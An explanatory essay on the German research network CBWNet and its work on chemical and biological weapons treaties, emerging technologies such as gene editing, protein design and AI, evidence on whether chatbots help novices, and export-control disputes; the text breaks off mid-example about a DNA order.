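# CBWNet on scientific review and emerging technologies in biological and chemical arms control

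## The two treaties and the founding of CBWNet

CBWNet is a publicly funded German research network that studies how to strengthen the international norms against chemical and biological weapons. Researchers at four institutions started it in April 2022. They use "norm" to mean a shared standard of conduct, either written into a treaty or accepted in practice. Part of their research covers synthetic biology (the design and building of organisms or their parts), gene editing, made-to-order DNA, automated laboratories and artificial intelligence. These tools, most of which are newer than the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, may help someone make a weapon, and some may also help detect one.

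The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons (toxins are poisons produced by living things). Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing it to 190 member states, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. They may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and those that owned any had to declare and destroy them. Both treaties build on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a response to the gas warfare of the First World War, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their development or stockpiling.

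The CWC established an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In *Speech by the Director-General of the OPCW*, Arias (2022) counted 3,379 inspections at destruction facilities and some 4,232 in industry. More than 99 percent of the declared stocks had been destroyed by then. No institution has a mandate to verify the BWC, as the Hamburg peace research centre ZNF points out in its description of *VERIBIO*, a project on that gap. Talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. The UN Secretary-General can have experts investigate an alleged use of biological weapons. Otherwise, states rely on annual declarations about relevant laboratories and activities, called confidence-building measures.

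### A weapon defined by its purpose

Both treaties define a weapon by its purpose rather than by a list, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Article I of the BWC covers biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine maker may therefore keep a dangerous bacterium, but a government breaks the treaty if it grows more of that bacterium than any vaccine programme could need.

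Article II of the CWC reaches the same result through an exception. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) count as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a purpose the convention permits and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

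The poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny shows how this applies to an agent that is on no list. In June 2020, an amendment added several Novichok nerve agents to the schedules, the lists of chemicals annexed to the CWC. Two months later, Navalny fell ill on a domestic flight. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden and two OPCW-designated laboratories found a Novichok agent that the amended schedules did not include. The convention still banned it, because whoever used it meant to poison a person. Kelle (2023), in *The CWC at 25*, stresses that the schedules are a tool for verification and not a definition of a chemical weapon. (Alexander Kelle coordinates CBWNet, but the German Foundation for Peace Research funded this article.) The same reasoning applies to molecules and microbes that have not yet been invented.

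### What the criterion leaves undone

Inspectors need to know which factories to visit, and customs officers need to know which drums to hold back. A rule about purposes is too general for this, so governments also need lists, thresholds, declaration forms and criminal statutes that name particular things. To keep these up to date, somebody has to notice a new development, and states have to agree on what it means before they make the changes.

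The Novichok amendment gives an idea of the pace. After the attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in March 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions to the schedules, and Russia put forward its own. The OPCW's Executive Council backed the joint proposal and recommended rejecting the Russian one. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the full conference of member states. The conference adopted both, after Russian modifications, in November 2019, the first time states had amended the schedules. The changes took effect 27 months after the attack, even though British authorities had identified the substance quickly.

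National law lags further behind. In 2018, only 122 of the 193 CWC members had fully enacted the measures the convention requires, and Kelle found the same figure in the OPCW's September 2022 report. Without such laws, the treaty still binds the government, but prosecutors may have no offence to charge a private citizen with.

BWC members find it hard to agree even on how to interpret events. They assess science at review conferences held every five years. The fifth, in 2001 and 2002, ended without a final document. *A Paradigm Shift in the CBW Proliferation Problem* (Kelle, Nixdorff and Dando, 2008) noted that states therefore went more than ten years without an agreed record of what recent science meant for the treaty. Unlike the CWC, the BWC has no standing scientific advisory board.

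Purpose is also harder to observe than a substance. Research on defence against biological weapons is legal, but it has to address some of the same questions as research on attack. The same knowledge, materials or equipment can serve peaceful and hostile ends, which is known as the dual-use problem. Kelle and colleagues note that biodefence funding at the US National Institutes of Health grew from $53 million in fiscal year 2001 to a requested $1.8 billion in 2006, and say such increases are always likely to raise questions.

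Whether the definition itself needs work is disputed. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) conclude that the BWC's broad, intent-based wording is future-proof, and they develop a tiered risk assessment to make it usable. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), an entry in a competition for young biosecurity researchers, argues for expanding the convention. CBWNet was a partner of that competition, but the views are the entrants' own. Kelle's position on chemical weapons is closer to that of Bijl, Cürük and Ding. He wanted CWC members to reaffirm the general purpose criterion and clarify that it covers more than the use of toxic chemicals between states, rather than respond to each newly discovered poison. That would have settled an argument about scope, but states would still have had to write their own national legislation.

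### German work before the network

Several of the people who later formed CBWNet had already worked on biological and chemical arms control for years. *Die multilaterale Rüstungskontrolle von chemischen Waffen am Scheideweg* (Höhl and Kelle 2003), written for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), examined the CWC at the time of its first review conference. At Hamburg, the ZNF's *CBM Project* dealt with the BWC's annual declarations. In a Frankfurt project on biological disarmament, documented in Normative Orders' *From Biological Disarmament to Biosecurity*, Harald Müller and Una Becker-Jakob studied how norms against weapons of mass destruction change. Becker-Jakob, now Una Jakob, is one of CBWNet's researchers.

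The most ambitious of these earlier studies is the 2008 report, published by the German Foundation for Peace Research. Two of its three authors worked in Britain, Kelle at Bath and Malcolm Dando at Bradford. The third, Kathryn Nixdorff, was a microbiologist at Darmstadt. They drew the text from a 2006 book.

Kelle and colleagues argued that biology had changed the threat, most deeply through new knowledge of the human body. Once scientists understand at the molecular level how the body regulates itself, an attacker can start with a process to disrupt, rather than with an agent, and look for a compound that disrupts it. The familiar fear was that someone would make a germ more dangerous. Experiments that alarmed people around 2001 fitted that pattern, including an Australian study that unintentionally made a mousepox virus more virulent and the chemical synthesis of infectious poliovirus.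 Kelle and colleagues considered most of them variations on the older threat.

They worked this out for the immune system and for the nervous system with its hormones. The two systems constantly exchange signals, so interfering with one also upsets the other. The substances involved, bioregulators, are organic compounds that control bodily functions. Many are plain chemicals, so both the CWC and the BWC cover them.

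Much of the evidence came from the drug industry. By one estimate quoted in the report, American laboratories screened more than a million new compounds a year and dropped 50,000 of them because they were toxic. Someone looking for toxic compounds could use the same databases that help companies discard them. The report also discusses at length the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, when Russian forces pumped in a derivative of the painkiller fentanyl to end a hostage crisis. About 130 of some 830 hostages died, roughly 16 percent. The report compares this with a lethality of around 7 percent for the chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas used in the First World War, to show how misleading the label "non-lethal" was.

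This evidence shows that misuse was possible and, in the Moscow case, that a government would use a type of medical drug on a crowd, but not that anyone was building weapons around the immune system. The report acknowledges that a state seeking chemical weapons doesn't need the latest science, and later cases support this. The agents in the Syrian and Russian cases that Kelle reviewed in 2023 were chlorine, sarin and Novichok compounds, none of them a product of the new biology. The thesis is best read as a forecast of how scientific knowledge would develop.

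Kelle and colleagues argued that forecasts matter even though the general purpose criterion already covers future developments, because a treaty regime needs to be robust as well as effective. A regime is effective if it changes what states do and the weapons stay absent. It is robust if states still expect one another to follow its norms when those norms come under strain. If nobody attends to new technology, it can weaken robustness even while the legal text remains sound. For the CWC, they pointed to the chemical industry, which was moving from large dedicated plants to small ones that switch products quickly. The inspection rules dated from the late 1980s and were written for the older kind of plant, and many member states did not want to adapt them.

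Nixdorff took this concern further in a project at Darmstadt from May 2007 to April 2009. The Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *The Life Sciences Revolution and Future Biochemical Arms Control* records the question behind the project, which was whether scientific change might so overwhelm the BWC, without an organisation or adequate compliance measures, that its members would lose the will to analyse the changes at all.

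The 2008 report proposed a new treaty as the remedy, a Framework Convention on Biochemical Controls. It was modeled on the UN climate convention of 1992 and the World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003, in which states first agree on a broad framework and add specific duties later. The convention would have tied chemical and biological controls together, acknowledged the shift from agent to target, and prohibited exposing anyone to such materials without their prior informed consent. The report also considered other proposals, including common security standards for laboratories and an international criminal law convention, but found that each addressed only part of the problem.

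They acknowledged that the framework would not quickly repair the BWC or improve compliance with the CWC. The report presents the convention as soft law, without specific binding rules for states, yet calls for requiring its members to criminalize violations of the consent rule. Governments had failed to agree on this kind of specific, binding duty in 2001. No such convention has come about. The report's analysis of the problem has held up better than its proposed solution, and CBWNet took on the more modest task of strengthening norms that states have already accepted.

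### The network and its method

CBWNet began work in April 2022 with almost three million euros from the German research ministry. The Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH) leads it from its Berlin office and received about €864,000, according to IFSH's *25th Anniversary of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022). Kelle's research there includes disputes among states over the norms of the CWC. PRIF in Frankfurt studies compliance and enforcement, including how unproven allegations and disinformation affect the norms. International lawyer Thilo Marauhn's chair at the University of Giessen has a subproject that the university lists as "Multinormativität und Mehrebenensystem" (the coexistence of several kinds of norms at several levels of law and government).

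The fourth partner is ZNF, the University of Hamburg's Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker Centre for science and peace research, where Gunnar Jeremias heads the project. Of the four partners' tasks, ZNF's is the most closely related to technology. Universität Hamburg's *New collaborative project on chemical and biological weapons* (2022) lists research into possible misuse of new biotechnological procedures, interviews with experts, and analysis of treaties and legislation, and gives a budget of roughly €740,000. Jeremias said at the time that the partners would add "fake news" to the plan, after Russian claims about biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

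The first grant ran until March 2026. IFSH's *The CBW network for a comprehensive reinforcement of norms* reports that the ministry has approved follow-up funding from April 2026 to 2028.

The partners presented the network in Berlin on 29 April 2022, the 25th anniversary of the CWC's entry into force, to about 60 guests from government, parliament, international organisations and diplomacy. Kelle and Meier (2022) edited the first CBWNet working paper, *Launching the Competence Network CBWNet*, which is named after the event and covers the convention's achievements and future challenges. In his speech that day, Arias said the norm against chemical weapons was challenged but still strong because no actor had ever admitted to using them. Denial does suggest that governments fear the stigma, but it would also be expected from a government that intends to keep using the weapons.

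CBWNet's method is meant to help judge such cases. The researchers map the norms that make up each treaty regime, from the ban on use to the duty to cooperate in peaceful science, and ask where states dispute a norm's meaning, neglect it or break it. They are expected to propose ways to strengthen any norm they find weakening. Kelle's earlier book, *Prohibiting Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2014), also focused on the normative structure of both regimes.

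One example is Kelle's working paper on the CWC's trade rules, summarised in IFSH's *Working Paper on Norm Contestation in the CW Prohibition Regime*. CWC members must prevent the spread of chemical weapons and the means of making them, but they have also promised to cooperate in peaceful chemistry. Kelle followed the debate across the review conferences. States of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, press for more cooperation, while developed countries give priority to preventing proliferation and defend their export controls. He expects the conflicting interpretations to persist for the foreseeable future.

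Kelle's 2023 article also gives examples of a norm changing in content and of a new norm emerging. The CWC originally required owners of chemical weapons to destroy them by 2007, and extensions later moved the deadline to April 2012. When Libya, Russia and the United States could not meet that date either, the members decided in 2011, with only Iran voting against, to let the owners determine the earliest date they could manage. The duty to destroy the weapons therefore no longer had a fixed deadline. In June 2018, after Russian vetoes had ended a joint UN-OPCW investigation into attacks in Syria, a majority gave the OPCW the task of identifying the perpetrators. Kelle counts this as a new norm of attribution. He also takes the majority's condemnation of chemical attacks as a sign that the ban on use is robust, since a norm's strength depends partly on how others respond when someone breaks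 it. Other observers saw the whole system of restraint coming to an end. The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree about how much a response matters if it does not stop the next attack.

CBWNet's project poster, published by the research ministry BMBF, divides the work into eight packages, the seventh of which is called "Technology, risks and dual use". This package includes a mapping of relevant technologies, research on the scientific side of bioterrorism and dual-use research, and workshops that bring natural scientists together with lawyers and political scientists. The fifth working paper, by Krin and Jeremias (2023), belongs to this strand. The other packages deal with review conferences, implementation, disputes over norms, enforcement, the role of the superpowers and terrorism, and an edited volume is to draw the results together. The network is therefore interested in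 a new technology mainly for its effect on norms, for instance whether it makes a ban easier to evade or a violation easier to prove.

Two of the partners also study technology outside CBWNet. PRIF takes part in CNTR, a separate cluster for scientific and technical arms control research that follows developments in biology and chemistry. Jakob and Peter R. Schreiner co-lead CNTR's group on biological and chemical weapons. ZNF's *Current Projects* lists SynBio, a project on new biological risks where synthetic biology and AI overlap, separately from CBWNet. A publication by Jakob or Jeremias on new technology may therefore come from one of these projects rather than CBWNet.

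## What the network's researchers concluded about new technologies

CBWNet's fifth working paper is *Artificial Intelligence: Possible Risks and Benefits for BWC and CWC* (Krin and Jeremias 2023). Jeremias gave a lecture with the same title in Ankara on 21 November 2024 (Jeremias 2024). The positions described below come from the lecture, which he gave more than a year after the paper and which may differ from it in places. He spoke under his own name, as he did when he briefed a meeting of the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), an association of science academies, on AI and the BWC.

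Jeremias began the lecture with the familiar claim that weapons are becoming easier, faster and cheaper to build, so a breach of the two bans is growing more likely. Over the past two decades, people had said this about gene editing, fast DNA sequencing and synthetic biology, calling each a "game changer". He asked whether the label fits AI any better than it fit them.

### From gene editing to language models

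Gene editing changes an organism's DNA at a chosen place, most often with a method called CRISPR/Cas9. Someone could use it to make a bacterium or virus more harmful. Jeremias notes that AI makes editing more exact, but he treats it as an open question whether AI-guided editing could produce new viruses or bacteria. In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) expect that CRISPR-GPT, a language model that plans gene-editing experiments, could make editing more effective. (Their paper comes from a separate project in Hamburg and Vienna, which Jeremias led.) The BWC bans an edited pathogen on the same terms as a natural one, but it is unclear how other states could tell whether an edit is meant for a vaccine or a weapon.

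Jeremias calls synthetic biology an umbrella term, much like "AI". It covers gene editing, protein design and work such as using machine learning to improve the harmless viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells. The worry in this field extends to agents that do not occur in nature, which would fall under the treaty's definition of a weapon but would not be on any list of known pathogens. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) describes a growing consensus that recent advances have undermined the assumptions behind list-based controls.

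It is uncertain how close anyone is to designing a new pathogen. The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) explains in *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence* (2026) that the large, high-quality datasets an AI model would need to design one do not exist, even for comparatively simple viruses. But the field is moving quickly. In August 2026 the medical news site aerzteblatt.de, in an article listed on TAB's project page, reported the first complete bacteriophages generated with AI, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

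Jeremias mentions DNA sequencing, which reads genetic material, mainly for its protective uses. Combining it with AI improves the detection of pathogens, and software can estimate whether unfamiliar DNA is likely to be dangerous. DNA synthesis, which produces genetic material, causes more concern because companies send made-to-order DNA by post and a customer might obtain dangerous material. Orders from abroad involve two duties under the BWC. Article III forbids states to pass on the means of making biological weapons, and Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange of materials and equipment for peaceful purposes. CWC members also disagree over how to balance preventing weapons with allowing trade.

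Cloud laboratories let customers run experiments over the internet on robotic equipment. They can spare users some of the manual work that has always been an obstacle to making a weapon. TAB notes that customers still need to know which methods to use and how the laboratory operates, although AI may reduce this need in future. Fully autonomous systems for a particular agent would require expensive research and expertise in several fields. Sabra and colleagues describe a recent system, BioMARS, that combines language models with robots to design, plan and carry out biological experiments. Jeremias stresses that robotic laboratories still need people. He sees the main change as the technology no longer being confined to one country. Both treaties rely on each state to enforce the ban at home, so it matters which state is responsible for an experiment when the customer, the software company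 and the robots are in three different countries.

Programs such as AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Related tools design new proteins to specification. Jeremias sees potential for misuse in proteins that act on the body but that no organism yet uses, and adds that the same tools speed up the development of medical countermeasures. The US National Academies judged in March 2025 that current or near-term AI tools could design biomolecules, including toxins, according to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*. In their report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the Academies also found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks. TAB cites experiments in which toxins, particularly larger ones, lost their function when redesigned with open-source models, and expects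 that making a newly designed toxin function would require laborious laboratory work.

Drug-design software searches for places in the body where a medicine could act, models compounds that might act there, and predicts toxicity. The 2008 report warned that toxicity data could guide someone looking for toxic compounds, and Jeremias extends that warning to AI. He adds that the software might reveal which groups in a population are more susceptible to certain diseases. He thinks it would be most powerful if it could search genetic, physiological and toxicological data together. A toxic compound found this way would not be on any of the CWC's schedules, so inspectors would have no routine reason to look for it.

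Some fear that language models such as ChatGPT, which answer questions in ordinary language, could guide an untrained person in developing chemical or biological weapons. Jeremias asks whether states should use their duty to implement the conventions nationally (Article IV of the BWC and Article VII of the CWC) to outlaw the use of AI for prohibited purposes. He also thinks it quite likely that someone will use AI to spread disinformation about these weapons. That would affect the treaties even if nobody built a weapon, because states judge one another's compliance partly on public claims.

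Unlike the earlier tools, AI belongs to computer science rather than biology or chemistry, and this difference matters legally. Jeremias groups it with 3D printing as a technology that can help with many tasks. He cites the BWC's first review conference to argue that the treaty covers AI as an enabling technology, but he leaves open how far that coverage extends.

### A designed protein under both treaties

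Jeremias calls the design of new proteins a "new case for overlap" between the BWC and the CWC. For example, a research group might design a protein that no living thing makes, which fits a receptor in the human body and turns some function up or down. The group might want a medicine, but a larger dose of the protein could incapacitate a person.

The CWC covers toxic proteins without much difficulty because a protein is a chemical. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. Whether a group's protein counts as a medicine or a weapon depends on the group's purpose and the quantity it keeps.

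Under the BWC, the answer depends on what "toxin" means. Malcolm Dando, Kelle and Michael Crowley discuss the term in their chapter of *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), a book edited by Ajey Lele in New Delhi. Kelle's co-authors are at Bradford, and the chapter gives the three authors' own views. Scientists usually reserve the word for poisons from plants, animals and microbes. The World Health Organization argued in 2004 that the treaty's use of the word is broader and also covers the body's own bioregulators, because many of them are poisonous in large amounts. Its example was wasp venom, which everyone regards as a toxin even though its active ingredient is histamine, which the human body also produces.

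By this reasoning, a natural hormone used as a weapon would fall under the BWC. But as Dando, Kelle and Crowley point out, the member states have never formally agreed that bioregulators count as toxins. The designed protein's status is even less clear, because it has no natural original. A lawyer could argue that it is a synthetic relative of a bioregulator, or that it becomes a biological product once engineered bacteria make it. Both arguments are reasonable, and the member states have made no decision that settles the question.

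The chemical and biological weapons treaties both cover toxins, so those working under each treaty can leave toxins to the other. For two decades the OPCW focused on destroying declared stockpiles and paid little attention to toxins, while BWC members concentrated on pathogens. Some observers therefore saw a gap in how toxins were handled. The final document of the BWC's 2022 review conference uses the phrase "toxin weapons" only in the treaty's full title, which appears 16 times.

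The OPCW has begun to catch up. In 2023 a temporary group of its scientific advisers named nine toxins, or families of toxins, as the most relevant for investigations of alleged use. Seven are not on the schedules, and the OPCW would need outside laboratories to help identify them. All nine occur in nature. A newly designed protein would be even harder to identify, because investigators might have no reference sample to compare it with.

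Adding every new molecule to the schedules would not solve this, and it could hinder legitimate uses, as the listing of saxitoxin did. Saxitoxin, which causes paralytic shellfish poisoning, is one of two toxins on the schedules, along with ricin. States had to give 30 days' notice before sending it across a border, which was far too slow for health authorities who needed a sample to test for an outbreak. In 1999 the OPCW exempted small quantities for diagnosis.

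### What the absence of known cases can show

Jeremias argues mainly from history. The earlier "game changers" transformed biotechnology and brought it closer to chemistry, but there is no known case of militaries or terrorists using them for attack. He concludes that they were enabling technologies, like others before them, and that AI belongs in the same category. He does not call AI harmless, and he asks whether there is a tipping point and where it would lie.

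In the 2000s, several founders of synthetic biology predicted that the skills to engineer organisms would spread to almost anyone. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) quotes Rob Carlson, one of the field's early advocates, on the "inevitable" "proliferation of skills", but treats the idea that terrorists would benefit as a myth. No known attack since then has contradicted that assessment.

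Knowledge of biological weapons programmes is unreliable, because states hide them more carefully than almost anything else and foreign intelligence services have a poor record of finding them. Cross and Carus (2025), two American specialists on biological weapons, review this record in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*. In the Second World War, the Allies overestimated the German programme and had little idea of the extent of the Japanese one. Near the end of the Cold War, American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. A small programme today would be even harder to spot, because its research would look almost exactly like civilian research. The US government stated in April 2025 that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. If that is right, nobody outside those programmes can say with confidence whether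 they use gene editing.

Attacks are also so rare that a period without one is only weak evidence that the risk has not grown. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious biological attack happens once in twenty years on average and that gene editing doubled this rate. The chance of seeing no attack in twelve years, roughly the time between the first CRISPR papers and the lecture, would be about 55 percent at the old rate and 30 percent at the doubled rate. Twelve years without an attack would then favour an unchanged rate over a doubled one by less than two to one. They are better evidence against a much larger increase, such as a tenfold one, which would almost certainly have produced an attack in that time.

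Another weakness of the argument is that it considers each technology separately. Sabra, Krin and colleagues' *Anthrax revisited* (2023), which Jeremias co-wrote, argues that it is the combination of different advances that can lower the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. If so, the uneventful history of each tool on its own is weak evidence of what happens when AI connects them.

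Cross and Carus offer a better reason for calm, based on why states want biological weapons, that does not depend on having seen every case. By their count, only about two dozen countries have had organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and never more than ten at once. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. Scientific advisers often pushed for a programme with only a vague idea of its military use, and other programmes grew out of fear of an enemy or a government's wish to kill its opponents quietly. The weapons were of little use on the battlefield, so most governments lost interest. Better laboratory tools do not change this by themselves, and Cross and Carus see no rise in the number of state programmes despite enormous progress in biology.

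Cross and Carus's argument supports Jeremias's doubts about game changers but is awkward for CBWNet, whose work starts from the importance of norms. They believe that states gave up biological weapons mainly because the weapons were not useful, and less because of the norm against them. They concede that governments hide their programmes partly because they fear the political consequences, so the norm has some force. Their argument also depends on the weapons remaining useless. They make an exception for assassination, sabotage and other small covert operations, where a state may value a weapon that is hard to trace. A new substance that acts on the body's regulation could suit these operations better than a battlefield, so technology might matter most in the cases they exclude.

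Oliver Meier, who co-edited the network's first working paper, is more concerned about AI than Jeremias is. He argued in the European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024) that AI can "facilitate and speed up" the development and manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. The two positions are compatible if a technology can help those who already want a weapon without making many others want one.

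### The Hamburg and Vienna survey

In the project behind the paper by Sabra and colleagues, researchers asked experts the "game changer" question. The German Foundation for Peace Research funded the project with €150,000. The team used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds, seeing the group's responses between rounds. The team approached 25 specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, of whom 13 gave interviews in February 2024. Twelve then completed online surveys and ten joined workshops. The panel also worked through biological attack scenarios, but the team withheld the results because they might help an attacker.

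Eleven of the twelve panel members expected synthetic agents to become more relevant than conventional ones within 50 years. Eight of the eleven placed them "within the realm of possibilities" within ten years, which doesn't mean they expected them to overtake conventional agents by then. The panel picked AI tools for protein design, machine learning that predicts chemical reactions, and language models as the most important converging technologies. Desktop DNA synthesizers, gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities) and synthetic bioregulators topped its list of advances that might cause security problems within ten years.

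The same experts were much less worried when they compared these dangers with others. In a ranking by points, naturally occurring pathogens came first with 54, followed by the accidental release of a natural pathogen (42), its deliberate release (39) and, last, the deliberate release of a genetically modified one (31). The panel agreed that today's defences suffer from a lack of risk awareness, poor security training and inadequate checks on who enters high-security laboratories, and it did not regard technology as the main weakness.

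A panel of twelve can show how some specialists think, but it cannot measure a risk. All twelve said they had at least moderate knowledge of biosecurity, but only seven said the same about synthetic weapons agents, the subject of the forecast. Sabra and colleagues invited no specialists in the converging technologies, and they acknowledge that an AI expert would have been an asset. The survey also predates the current generation of AI models.

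### Whether chatbots help beginners

Jeremias told his audience in Ankara that lay people "are not (yet) enabled" to make a biological weapon by asking a chatbot. He discussed an experiment whose authors concluded that intelligent students without a background in biology could use chatbots to identify known dangerous pathogens and find out how to acquire them. He objected that such students might have found all of this without AI. A fair test needs a comparison group with internet access but no chatbot, and several researchers have since run such trials.

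According to TAB's review of the results, several newer language models score well above human experts on written tests of relevant knowledge. Studies of how much a model improves a person's performance over an ordinary internet search have had inconsistent results. In one recent study, undergraduates with little or no background in biology used several models together and sometimes came close to or passed expert level on biological questions and tasks. It is unclear how much this would help them in a real laboratory.

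The most direct evidence comes from a first large laboratory trial, in which undergraduates with little or no biology or laboratory experience attempted basic tasks involved in producing a relatively simple virus. Those who used language models from mid-2025 did no better than those with conventional internet tools. This is better evidence than Cross and Carus had in October 2025, when they wrote that they knew of no public attempt to try out AI advice in practice. The result is consistent with their view, shared by many earlier writers, that most attempts would stall at the move from design to physical work.

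TAB concludes that AI is at present unlikely to lower the barriers substantially for people with little or no specialist knowledge, and it considers far-reaching scenarios, such as a beginner producing a pandemic virus, improbable. However, it concludes that AI could make a significant difference to simple attacks of the kind terrorists have carried out before, by helping attackers obtain an agent or evade the checks on DNA orders.

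The lecture's judgement therefore fits the best evidence on beginners, but that evidence is becoming outdated. Developers have released considerably stronger models since mid-2025, and TAB says it cannot reliably predict what those models will change. TAB's agreement with Jeremias is also not fully independent. He was a consultant on its study, according to the University of Hamburg's *Dr. Gunnar Jeremias*, and his Hamburg colleagues and their partners in Vienna supplied a background study. The summary of that background study, the University of Hamburg's *Biotechnology And Artificial Intelligence*, states that a threat from new weapons developed with AI "cannot be ruled out".

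Jeremias expresses more concern in his later work than in his lecture. In their 2026 paper, Sabra and colleagues, including Jeremias, maintain that language models substantially lower the technical barriers to misuse and that biological design tools raise what a capable person can achieve. The results of the laboratory trial suggest otherwise for beginners, but there is much less evidence about trained biologists. TAB names doctoral students as a group whose possible gains from AI still need study. These students already have many of the practical skills that the undergraduates in the trial lacked.

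## Proposals for governing dual-use research and trade

Researchers connected with CBWNet have made few firm proposals for governing dual-use research and trade. In the second half of his Ankara lecture, Jeremias went through the BWC and the CWC article by article, mostly asking questions. He said firmly that the treaty regimes need up-to-date information about technology and that states should explore AI as an aid to verification. He also concluded that the two treaties would be "overstrained" if given a central role in governing AI, and named a multilateral AI convention as "the possible way out". He left open whether states should pass new criminal laws, control AI exports or include AI in their annual declarations.

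### National law and research rules

Jeremias asked whether states should outlaw the misuse of AI and suggested discussing whether Article IV of the BWC, which requires national enforcement, could help them coordinate their legislation on AI and biosecurity.

A separate AI offence would add little in a country that already enforces the bans on biological and chemical weapons. German law, for example, punishes anyone who develops such a weapon or helps someone else to do so, whatever tools they use. Laws that require a hostile purpose do not cover a company that releases a capable AI model without testing how people could misuse it, because the company has no such purpose. Rules on testing and access could cover it, and states would have reason to agree on them because a model released in one country is soon available in others.

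Research raises the same difficulty, since a scientist whose results could help an attacker usually has no hostile purpose either. CNTR (2024), the separate research cluster, describes Germany's response. The government asked the German Ethics Council for an opinion in 2013, and a year later the council recommended codes of conduct and a legally binding framework for the most sensitive research. The German Research Foundation and the national academy Leopoldina preferred self-regulation and stressed that the constitution protects freedom of research. Their approach prevailed, and their 2022 update addresses all academic disciplines.

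Nixdorff's *International Biosecurity Governance Evolution within the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), written for CBWNet, deals with governance at the international level. Jeremias's separate project on synthetic biology also aimed to propose changes to Germany's bioeconomy research strategy, according to the German Foundation for Peace Research.

CNTR attributes these problems to states having agreed internationally on definitions that depend on purpose, while each state largely decides for itself how to apply them. Even the OPCW has only a limited say. CNTR thinks the most promising remedy, though a difficult one, would be objective criteria that leave less room for interpretation without narrowing the ban.

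The tiered risk assessment by Bijl and colleagues is an attempt to set such criteria. They wrote it for the 2025 Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition, sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit), CBWNet and six other partners. Another entry, *Redefining Biological Weapons*, proposes extending the BWC to cover infrastructure damage and threats that combine cyber and biological means. Neither paper states CBWNet's view.

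### Export controls and the promise of cooperation

Export controls are preventive measures that governments use to limit international trade in certain goods (Viterbo 2022, *Obligations Related to Transfers of CBRN Weapons and Dual-Use Items*). The BWC's ban on transfers does not include a list of goods for customs officers to check. Many industrial countries coordinate their lists in the Australia Group, an informal body founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons. CNTR notes that governments favoured such non-binding arrangements because they could still decide for themselves who receives which goods. Governments often put loyalty to allies ahead of arms control.

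AI fits poorly into this system. Jeremias listed hardware, software, cloud computing and model outputs as things that could be controlled, and noted general criticism of the idea. He also asked what role the 1540 Committee might play. The committee oversees a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, including through export controls. CNTR thinks the resolution has had only limited success in settling who decides on dual-use questions.

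Kelle's CBWNet working paper, *Non-transfer vs International Cooperation?*, covers a long-running dispute over such controls. IFSH describes the divisions between non-aligned and developed states at the CWC review conferences as persistent.

The dispute over export controls predates the CWC. In 1992, while negotiators were finishing the treaty, the Australia Group's members promised to review their controls with the aim of removing them for states that fully complied with it. They kept the group and its lists, and non-aligned states have objected ever since. In 2011 CWC members agreed on a framework for cooperation under Article XI, but this did not end the dispute. The review conferences of 2018 and 2023 closed without a consensus document, though more because of disagreement over Syria than over trade.

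Kelle has good reason to expect the conflicting interpretations to persist. The arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders describes Article XI as an incentive for states that had no chemical weapons and faced no chemical threat. Such states can see export controls as a broken promise. Developed states can answer that the treaty also forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons. Both sides can cite a binding article, and no court or agency decides between them.

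BWC members have the same dispute over Article X. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University point out that each state decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance. Some states deny that it obliges them to transfer any particular technology, and cite the aid they already give.

Any new control on biotechnology would probably run into this dispute. For instance, if a small group of producing countries restricted exports of DNA synthesisers, other states would object under Article X even if the security case was sound. Controls would be easier to defend if they also applied to domestic customers or came with training and equipment for poorer countries.

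Experts from 32 countries discussed a similar problem with AI in Trieste in February 2024, at a meeting where Jeremias gave one of the briefings. InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) records concerns that over-regulation might harm biosecurity and that restricting access to AI tools might limit international cooperation.

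### An order for synthetic DNA

Suppose a university laboratory in Kenya orders a viral gene from a company in Germany to check that its diagnostic test works. The virus is on the European Union's export control list.

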